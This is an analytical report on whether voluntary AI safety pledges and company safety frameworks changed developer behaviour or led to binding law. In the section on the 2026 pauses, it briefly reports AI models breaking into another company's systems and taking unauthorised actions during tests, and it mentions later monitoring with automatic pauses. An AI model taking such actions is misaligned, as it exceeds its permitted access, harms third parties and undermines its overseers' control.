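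Access improved soon afterwards. Anthropic gave the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models before and after release. By the end of the year, the two institutes had jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

By September 2025 the companies' positions had nearly reversed. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) describes OpenAI and Anthropic building closer relationships with testing bodies while campaigners accused Google DeepMind of failing to keep its commitments. The Bletchley statement stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain why the companies' behaviour changed. The later agreements with specific institutes are a more likely cause, though companies may have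 signed them because they had already come to want outside testing.

### What the Seoul commitments require

The Seoul commitments are much more specific. According to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies promised to publish a framework on severe risks by the summit in France. They also promised to:

- assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
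- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and check whether a model has crossed them;
- explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds;
- set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold.

The last item includes the most demanding promise in any of the summit texts, which is that "in the extreme" a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. The White House commitments contained no such promise. The Seoul signatories also reaffirmed practices that match the eight White House commitments almost item for item.

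But each company decides where its thresholds lie, whether a model has crossed them and whether its safeguards are good enough. Governments and other "trusted actors" should have some input on the thresholds. A company may change its approach later if it explains the change publicly, and it may keep details private if they are commercially sensitive enough. So the promise could demand a great deal or nothing, depending on choices that companies make after signing. The test of depth that Downs and colleagues propose is hard to apply here, since nobody could tell in May 2024 how far the promise would require companies to depart from their plans.

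The companies agreed to explain whether outsiders play any part in checking their adherence, but they did not appoint anyone to check.

### Who published a framework

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve published frameworks in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), an edition from December of that year. All twelve belong to companies that signed the Seoul commitments. The companies published their first versions on these dates:

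| First version | Companies | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Before Bletchley |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Five months before Seoul |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Four days before Seoul |
| June 2024 | Naver | After Seoul |
| July 2024 | Magic | After Seoul |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | The month of the Paris summit |
| By March 2025 | Nvidia | Around or just after the Paris summit |

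The eight signatories missing from METR's list are 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. As of December 2025, 60% of signatories had therefore followed through on publication, with no additions since March. This figure slightly overstates how promptly they published, because xAI's first version was a draft.

Whether a company published a framework seems to depend partly on its nationality. Nine of the eleven American signatories published one, compared with three of the nine from other countries and none of the three from China. But companies from the same country also differed. In South Korea, Naver published a framework and Samsung did not, and in the United Arab Emirates, G42 published one and the Technology Innovation Institute did not.

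Some of the eight have a possible but weak excuse. The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company without such a model could argue that it had nothing to write a framework about. But these companies chose to sign a pledge about frontier models, and Naver and Cohere both published frameworks even though they were not obviously closer to the frontier than Mistral.

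Frameworks that appeared in 2026 would be weaker evidence that the Seoul commitments had an effect, because a California law has required large frontier developers to publish one since January. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires companies with the riskiest models to give a framework to regulators, who need not make it public. IBM and Mistral have both signed that code, so either may have a framework that outsiders can't read. There is little sign that Mistral has caught up in other ways. It was one of three companies given a failing overall grade in a July 2026 review organised by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

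### Did the deadline cause the frameworks?

Three of the twelve companies had a framework before they signed, so signing the commitments led at most nine of the twenty signatories (45%) to publish one. But one of the three, Google DeepMind, published four days before the announcement and presumably knew what was coming, so it may have written its framework partly with Seoul in mind.

Magic, by contrast, seems more likely to have signed the commitments because it already had a framework than to have written a framework because it had signed. The September 2024 copy of the commitments lists only the original sixteen signatories, which did not include Magic. According to the update history of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), officials added further names on 7 February 2025, when Magic's policy was about seven months old.

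The February cluster is the best evidence of an effect. Eight companies published their first framework between June 2024 and February 2025, six of them in the final month. If each had picked one of those nine months at random, the chance of six or more choosing February would be about 1 in 23,000. Companies watch one another, so their choices weren't really independent, but it is very hard to believe that the summit's date had no influence.

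This shows only that the deadline affected when companies published. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, where members were already exchanging advice on frameworks, and they might have published later in 2025 without a summit. In that case, the Seoul commitments only brought some documents forward by several months.

Companies may also have published their frameworks because they expected regulation. The first draft of the EU's code, released in November 2024, included a requirement for a similar document, and the legal duties behind the code were due to begin in August 2025. That gave companies a reason to write a framework, but not to publish it in early February. American regulation is an even less likely explanation, since President Trump had cancelled President Biden's executive order on AI in January and the new administration was hostile to safety rules.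 At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to Fortune (2025). Companies published as political pressure from Washington was falling, which makes it more plausible that the promise itself influenced them.

Comparing signatories with other companies also provides weak evidence that the commitments had an effect. By METR's count, none of the companies that didn't sign, which include large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, had published a framework by December 2025. But the Chinese companies that did sign hadn't published one either, and few leading developers outside China hadn't signed.

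The deadline probably caused between a few and nine companies to publish a framework they would otherwise have published later or not at all. This is a better result than the evidence supports for most voluntary pledges.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

METR's list of common elements can be used to check the frameworks against the most demanding Seoul promise. Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. Only six of the twenty signatories have frameworks with both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's framework has neither. Reviewers in the July 2026 assessment concluded that four of the six companies with both conditions had since weakened or dropped promises to pause.

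The promise the company made in Seoul still applies when a condition is missing, but the company has not explained the process it would follow to keep that promise, even though the commitments required it to.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough assessment of the frameworks' quality. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, supporting quotations and reasons, so other people can check their judgements.

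Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of its peers on every criterion:

| | Median framework | Best of all peers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
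| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The combined framework does well because companies have different strengths. For example, Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. The 54% figure undercuts the excuse that nobody yet knows how to write a stricter framework, because at least one company has already committed in writing, at least in part, to each practice included. It doesn't show that one company could adopt all of them at once, or that companies with stronger commitments have kept them.

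The low scores don't by themselves show that companies broke their Seoul promises. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote this study, and it includes measures the companies never promised, such as an internal audit function, on which seven of the twelve scored zero. Stelling and colleagues also caution that they scored the presence of commitments, not their quality, and that a company's practice may differ from its documents.

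Some of the weaknesses, however, involve things the Seoul text covers. Signatories agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. But all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. An outsider often couldn't tell whether a company had followed such a framework, because almost any decision would be consistent with it.

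The first company to publish scored highest, and one that published in the month of the deadline scored lowest. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but this is what we would expect if early publishers wanted a framework for their own use and some later ones mainly wanted to meet the deadline.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had published a framework before Seoul, but in 2025 critics accused it of breaking the commitments. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March, describing it as experimental, and published the first document on the model's safety testing about three weeks later. On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK released a letter from 60 British lawmakers, who wrote that releasing the model without details of its testing "sets a dangerous precedent". Time, which covered the letter in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, also confirmed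 that Google DeepMind had not given the British institute access before release. A spokesperson replied that the company had shared the model with the institute, but this must have been after the release.

Of the critics' two complaints, the one about access is weak. The Seoul text says risk assessments should consider results from outside evaluators and a company's home government "as appropriate", and it defines the home government by where the company has its headquarters. Google's headquarters are in California, although Google DeepMind's are in London. So the commitments did not clearly entitle the British institute to see the model first.

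The complaint about documentation is stronger. Signatories promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations and on how they are carrying out their commitments. They did not agree on a deadline, so Google could say that it kept the promise a little late or that the promise did not yet apply to an experimental release. But the public was already using the model, and if calling a release experimental postpones the duty to report, a company can decide for itself when that duty begins. Hersey notes that campaigners objected in particular to this "novel way to release new models".

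Google may well have followed its framework fully before the release, and none of this shows that it skipped its tests or ignored their results. But for about three weeks, nobody outside the company had the information to judge, and even afterwards outsiders had to rely on what Google chose to publish. Counting Google as compliant because it has a framework does not account for this problem.

### Reports to the G7

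Companies can also report on their safety practices through a scheme that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Japan started the process in 2023, and it produced an international code of conduct for developers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched the scheme on 7 February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Companies answer a common set of questions, and the OECD publishes their answers.

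Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that promised to take part in the first round of reporting on the G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The OECD stressed that listing an organisation did not mean endorsing or certifying it. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced reports from 19 organisations, and the total for that round eventually reached 24.

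Participation was decent for a new voluntary scheme, but the reports were disappointing. Reviewers found them short on detail, inconsistent in scope and hard to compare or verify, according to *Unmitigated?* (2026). A company could describe its process for managing risk without naming any risk it faced or any measure it had taken. The questions were partly at fault, because an organisation could answer them vaguely and still meet all the scheme's requirements. The loosely worded codes of Responsible Care had the same problem.

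The OECD released a revised version in May 2026, which *Unmitigated?* considers an improvement, and invited organisations to update their reports every year. The next review will include reports that arrived by 1 September 2026 (OECD, 2026). It should show whether the revised questions produce better answers. It could also allow comparisons over time, because companies that reported in both rounds will have answered similar questions.

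### What companies have delivered since New Delhi

By 2026 the summits had largely moved on from safety. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main declarations referred to AI safety 15 times at Bletchley, 14 times in Seoul, 6 times in Paris and not at all in New Delhi. Counting words is a crude measure, but companies' promises also shifted away from safety.

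Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and India's Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments in February 2026. They promised to publish anonymous, combined data on how people use their systems and to strengthen the testing of models in underrepresented languages and cultures. The Asia Group, a consultancy, says in *India's AI Trajectory* (2026) that the usage data is due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. It also expects companies to report their progress through channels such as the Hiroshima scheme.

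Neither promise requires a company to hold anything back. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that the official outcome left out risks, from child safety to loss of control, that people at the summit had discussed "with greater urgency than ever". The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more positive and hoped the commitments would start a process leading to binding agreements. Nolan (2026) reports both views in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*.

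OpenAI has published some usage data of the kind it promised. *How India uses ChatGPT* draws on a continuing series of aggregated, privacy-protected statistics. It covers only consumers, so it probably understates business use. OpenAI describes the series as an extension of its earlier research on ChatGPT, and Anthropic had been publishing an index of how people use Claude since February 2025, a year before the summit. Much of the early follow-through therefore seems to come from companies that promised something they were already doing. A better test will be whether signatories that had never published such data do so before Geneva.

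Companies' work on languages is harder to assess because they set no target for the number of languages or the quality of the tests. Anthropic announced work with three Indian organisations on locally relevant evaluations at the time of the summit. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) gave companies some guidance on testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and advanced cyber risks in multiple languages. It cites the New Delhi commitments and recommends, for example, that native speakers with expertise in the relevant risk write the tests, because translated English questions can miss local dangers.

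But the same document reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of more than 7,000 languages, and that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English. This matters for safety as well as fairness, because someone may be able to get dangerous help from a model by translating a request it would refuse in English. Five months after the summit, the Forum had offered advice and described the gap, but had no results showing that its members had narrowed it.

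In April, the campaigners Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) had already warned in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* that the promise could become a box-checking exercise, though they welcomed it as a "massive step forward". They want evaluators who are independent of the companies, and they want detailed results published regularly even when companies test their own models.

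Companies have commercial reasons to keep both promises. Publishing usage statistics attracts attention, and a model that works well in Hindi or Tamil will sell better in India, which Nolan reports had become Anthropic's second-largest market. Keeping these promises by 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that companies would keep one that costs them sales.

### The institutions that outlasted the meetings

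Defenders of the summits can point to the institutions that the summits helped create, which may have done more than the pledges. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit and quickly agreed partnerships with the new American institute and with Singapore, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Other governments followed, and in Seoul they agreed to link their institutes in an international network. Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the scientific evidence by a large group of experts under the leading AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

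Unlike a two-day meeting, a standing institute can hire specialists, build its own tests and keep returning to the same company. It may also find problems that the company missed. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute had discovered two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. This is better evidence of changed practice than anything in the frameworks because it involves specific flaws in a specific product and their repair, although the account comes from OpenAI. Fixing security flaws is also in a company's own interest, so the institute may have helped mainly by supplying information.

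The network has also produced some useful work. Singapore's institute led a test with government bodies from eight other jurisdictions, including Japan, Kenya and the EU, and they translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Safeguards against jailbreaks were consistently the weakest, especially outside English. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, used this result in its 2026 guidance, which also cited the International AI Safety Report's finding that multilingual safety is underdeveloped. It is not yet clear whether any developer tests its models differently as a result.

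How much credit the summits deserve for the AI safety institutes is debatable. Britain had set up the forerunner of its institute, the Frontier AI Taskforce, months before Bletchley, and would probably have kept some version of it without the summit. The summit more plausibly influenced how many other countries copied the idea and how soon. Governments pay for the institutes and can change their purpose. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to risks with security implications. In June 2025 the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on innovation and national security.

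Even so, both bodies survived a change of government and a sharp change in political mood, and they kept testing models while the summits turned to investment and access. They still depend on companies' consent for early access to many models. As Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro showed, even a company that was once the most cooperative developer can withdraw that consent for a particular model.

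## Do AI safety promises hold when keeping them becomes costly?

Promises to pause training or withhold a model are the hardest voluntary commitments to keep, because the company that keeps one is held back while its rivals carry on. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such promises. Later that year Anthropic and OpenAI each paused some training anyway, but no forum appears to have been the main reason.

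Publishing a safety framework takes some staff time, whereas pausing can make a developer lose its lead. In an essay covered by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Developers deciding whether to pause are therefore in the restraint game described earlier, with more players. A promise to pause also requires nothing of a developer until a model becomes dangerous enough to trigger it, so years of apparent compliance may only mean that nobody has had to keep the promise.

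### How Anthropic rewrote its promise

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. From the start, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

Under version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic would test each notably more capable model against a list of thresholds. If it could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it and add stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, against misuse and theft. If it could not show that those safeguards were good enough, it would "restrict model deployment and further scaling". If a model still in training became as capable as one that needed the stronger security, Anthropic would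 pause training until that security was ready. The chief executive and a designated officer would make the final judgements, and the company expected temporary measures to make drastic steps rare.

In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, the duty to delay depends on competitors:

| If Anthropic's safeguards fall short and... | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
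|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Restrict deployment and further training | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead |
| all close competitors can show strong safety measures | Same | Delay until it matches them |
| a close competitor has weak safety measures | Same | No duty to delay |

The situation in the last row is probably the most common one in a close race. The duties in the other two rows apply only to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as those that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

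The change is a bit smaller than it looks in the table. A footnote in version 2.2 already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 also retains some promises that don't depend on rivals, such as maintaining protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. But Anthropic previously had to stop unless it invoked an exception, and now it can continue unless one of two fairly unusual conditions holds.

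Anthropic replaced the old promise with more disclosure. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

Anthropic issued four more versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* by July, and METR lists version 3.4 as the latest. The April revision made clear that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit, which Anthropic (2026) described as a clarification, not a change of substance. In version 3.4, the company writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the formal commitments don't cover. Outsiders could hardly say that Anthropic had broken this statement, because it describes an attitude.

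The same version narrows the definition of the capability that triggers a duty to delay. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if overall AI progress were constant or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. The company says it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has found this hard to define.

In 2025, Anthropic had also revised promises shortly before they came due. In March it dropped a commitment to define tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, and later that month it first put the standard into effect. Anthropic gave reasons for both changes, and they may be good ones, but a company that can adjust a standard just before it has to meet it will rarely fail to comply.

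### The competitor clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI made its safeguards depend on rivals before Anthropic did. In April 2025 it added a clause to its framework that lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI reasons that such a release makes the world more dangerous and limits how much its own safeguards can reduce that danger. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI must confirm that a rival has released such a model, publicly admit the change and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the rival.

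Google DeepMind made a vaguer statement in February 2025. It wrote that its adoption of the measures in its framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because the measures would protect society only if all the relevant companies took them.

In its framework from the same month, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached the critical threshold if the company could not reduce the risk. But a model reached that threshold only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a rival had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's would presumably no longer qualify, and Meta could continue developing it without invoking any exception.

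Each clause is reasonable on its own, but together they let the least careful developer loosen everyone else's promises. OpenAI's clause is the best designed of the four because it requires the company to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the rival it is responding to. But if that rival's safeguards were very weak, OpenAI could still weaken its own a lot.

### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the broadest outside review of these changes. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, and the organisers averaged the grades. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally". Reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" and argued that the retreat had undermined safety frameworks across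 the industry.

| | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |

The grades are expert judgements. Reviewers chose their own weights, and their individual marks are confidential. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, and some panel members are also campaigners, including Sneha Revanur, who runs the advocacy group Encode. The finding about pause pledges depends less on judgement, because anyone can compare old and new versions of a framework. For Anthropic, the comparison clearly supports the finding.

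The grades are a poor guide to whether a company kept its pause promise. Anthropic's overall grade was C+ both before and after it rewrote its policy, and its framework still got the highest mark of the nine. Frameworks account for only four of the 37 indicators, and better disclosure can make up for a weaker commitment.

According to the index, Anthropic and OpenAI had instead each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But each proposal depended on companies in several countries, including China, stopping together under verifiable terms, and none defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

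### Should a company keep a promise that no longer works?

Anthropic defends its rewrite partly by arguing that keeping the old promise could have made the world less safe. In its view, if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research.

The company also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Some future safeguards may be impossible for any single company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites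 a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the promise on paper by defining future safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them. It argues that this would have betrayed the policy's purpose, and that it was better to admit the problem before its models reached those levels. This is a fairly strong argument, because if Anthropic was not going to stop alone, it is better that people know. The old policy also seems to have done some good. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better filters for weapons-related content, but by its own account the cost of those filters was reasonable, so they were not a severe test.

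Critics reply that a promise is of little use if the company can withdraw it when it becomes inconvenient. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. In a statement to the press, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. But competition is the reason a promise to pause is needed. If the promise lapses when rivals get close, outsiders learn little from it that they couldn't already infer from the company's commercial interest.

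The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to hold back models that are too dangerous. Anthropic can now go ahead while acknowledging that the risk from the whole industry is high, if it explains why. But the Seoul text permits publicly explained changes of approach, so Anthropic can probably argue that it has complied.

Both sides have a point, and much of the disagreement is about advance notice. Anthropic's rules require its board to approve a change, but the company can publish it on the day it takes effect. A rival that was holding back because Anthropic had promised to might therefore get no warning. If weaker terms took effect only several months after publication, Anthropic could still correct an unworkable promise, and others would have some time to respond.

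In theory, a conditional promise can support restraint among companies that can see what the others are doing. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions apply. The condition that all close competitors have strong safety measures also seems far from being met, since the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Those companies would matter, though, only if they were close to building a highly capable model.

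### Pauses after the summer's incidents

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. That was the company's own choice about a customer. In June, however, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model within days of the release, citing national security, so that withdrawal isn't evidence of voluntary restraint.

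The first training pauses followed security incidents. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute.

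Some people in the industry credited the pauses to an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. A popular commentator, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, called the pauses a possible "success story" for the letter. But according to Nolan, the incidents also prompted the letter, so the letter and the pauses would have come close together even if the letter had no effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The incidents are the simpler explanation, though the letter may have made it easier to extend or announce the pauses.

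Along with these pauses, OpenAI added monitoring that alerts staff to worrying model behaviour and automatically pauses the activity if they can't resolve the alert within 30 minutes. Anthropic built a similar tool and blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

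The Bletchley summit may have contributed indirectly to Anthropic's pause, but only to the limited extent that it deserves credit for the British institute. The institute influenced the company through a test that exposed a specific failure, which Anthropic might otherwise have learned of later. No one has shown that the summit pledges on pausing had as much influence.

### Anthropic's November delay

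On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better secure its model weights and improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing capabilities to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

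Anthropic's policy did not clearly require this restraint. Amodei's description of a close race suggests that the company lacked the clear lead that would have triggered a duty to delay, and it had earlier played down the value of stopping alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) relays a quotation in which Anthropic said that a pause by a single developer would "change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing. A weaker written promise therefore did not prevent restraint, but it also gave nobody a reason to expect it.

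The delay may have hurt Anthropic less than it seems. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would use the time and computing power for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a public deception. A third suggested that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn, in which case Anthropic lost little ground to it. Investors didn't seem worried either, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. However, one morning's trading is weak evidence of how much a delay hurts a company.

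Its effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities is probably small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled a median delay of two or three days, about 5–7% of the six weeks, and considers this a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The delay is short mainly because Anthropic continued the rest of its research.

Anthropic also announced an experiment that could matter more. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Lifland's group estimates that continuing this throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the 14-day wait would delay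 superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently support the group's estimates. In that model, the wait has a limited effect because researchers keep using the previous system, which is only slightly worse.

These estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI speeds up its own development, and the AI Futures Project favours a much longer pause. The estimates also measure only how long dangerous capabilities take to arrive. Six weeks could still be valuable if Anthropic used the time to make its model weights much harder to steal.

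Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had led to the delay. The summer's events still seem to have influenced the company's thinking. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had called for slower development, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, and had cited the Hugging Face breach as a warning. The prospect of legislation may also have played a part. Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of principles the company wants in law, and a new Congress was due to meet in January.

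A forum's influence is less evident. The passage announcing the delay does not cite a summit or White House pledge. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) does mention the White House accord of September 2026, but for advocating embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic describes its own commitment to them as voluntary and unilateral. The evaluators have since begun work and could check whether the company had really planned to start pretraining in November and what it did with its computers instead.

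## Do voluntary AI commitments lead to binding rules or take their place?

The European Union and California now legally require parts of the safety frameworks that AI companies first wrote voluntarily, and New York's requirements take effect on 1 January 2027. The White House and six companies instead agreed on new voluntary commitments in September 2026. It is too early to tell whether that agreement has taken the place of a federal law.

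A pledge could lead to a law if companies try out a practice and legislators see that it is workable and make it compulsory. Evidence for this would be a law that copies the pledge's wording, legislators who cite the pledge, and duties in the law that were missing from bills written before the pledge. A pledge could also take the place of a law if officials drop, weaken or postpone a viable bill because of the pledge. The same pledge could do both, by making a modest bill easier to pass and a stricter one harder to justify.

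### How the frameworks became law

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53.

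All three require the largest developers to have a safety framework, as the Seoul commitments did:

| | Seoul commitments | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish one | Give one to the EU's AI Office | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Thresholds | Say when a severe risk would be intolerable | Set criteria for acceptable risk | Describe thresholds for catastrophic risk | Much like SB 53 |
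| If the risk is too high | Do not develop or deploy the model | Do not proceed | No ban | No ban |
| Serious incidents | No specific duty to report | Report within 2–15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
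| Who can seek or impose it | Nobody | European Commission | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general |
| From when | | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU fines are for breaking the AI Act, not the code itself.

The EU code keeps the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous, because a signatory may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable under criteria it proposes itself. SB 53 keeps the thresholds but only requires the company to describe them and explain how its assessments affect its decision to deploy. The promise to hold back a dangerous model, which is the one most likely to cost a developer money, therefore has legal backing only in Europe.

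The Seoul commitments can't have produced the European duties. EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day the companies announced the commitments. The Act already required developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. It left the details to a code of practice, so the Seoul text could have influenced only those details.

California's interest in safety plans also predates the Seoul summit. An earlier bill, SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have required developers to write a safety protocol. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their frameworks a few months before that, so those frameworks are a more likely source of the idea than the summit.

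There is better evidence that voluntary practice influenced SB 53. The law's findings state that frameworks were already an industry practice among major developers, but that their reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public. Stelling and colleagues also observe that legislation uses the frameworks as a source and point of reference. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* reports that Senator Scott Wiener added disclosure requirements for the largest AI companies to the bill in July 2025, drawing on recommendations from experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had convened. By then twelve companies had frameworks, most of them published after the Seoul summit. The summit may have helped by making frameworks common enough for legislators to describe them as an industry practice.

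### Weaker than the first bills

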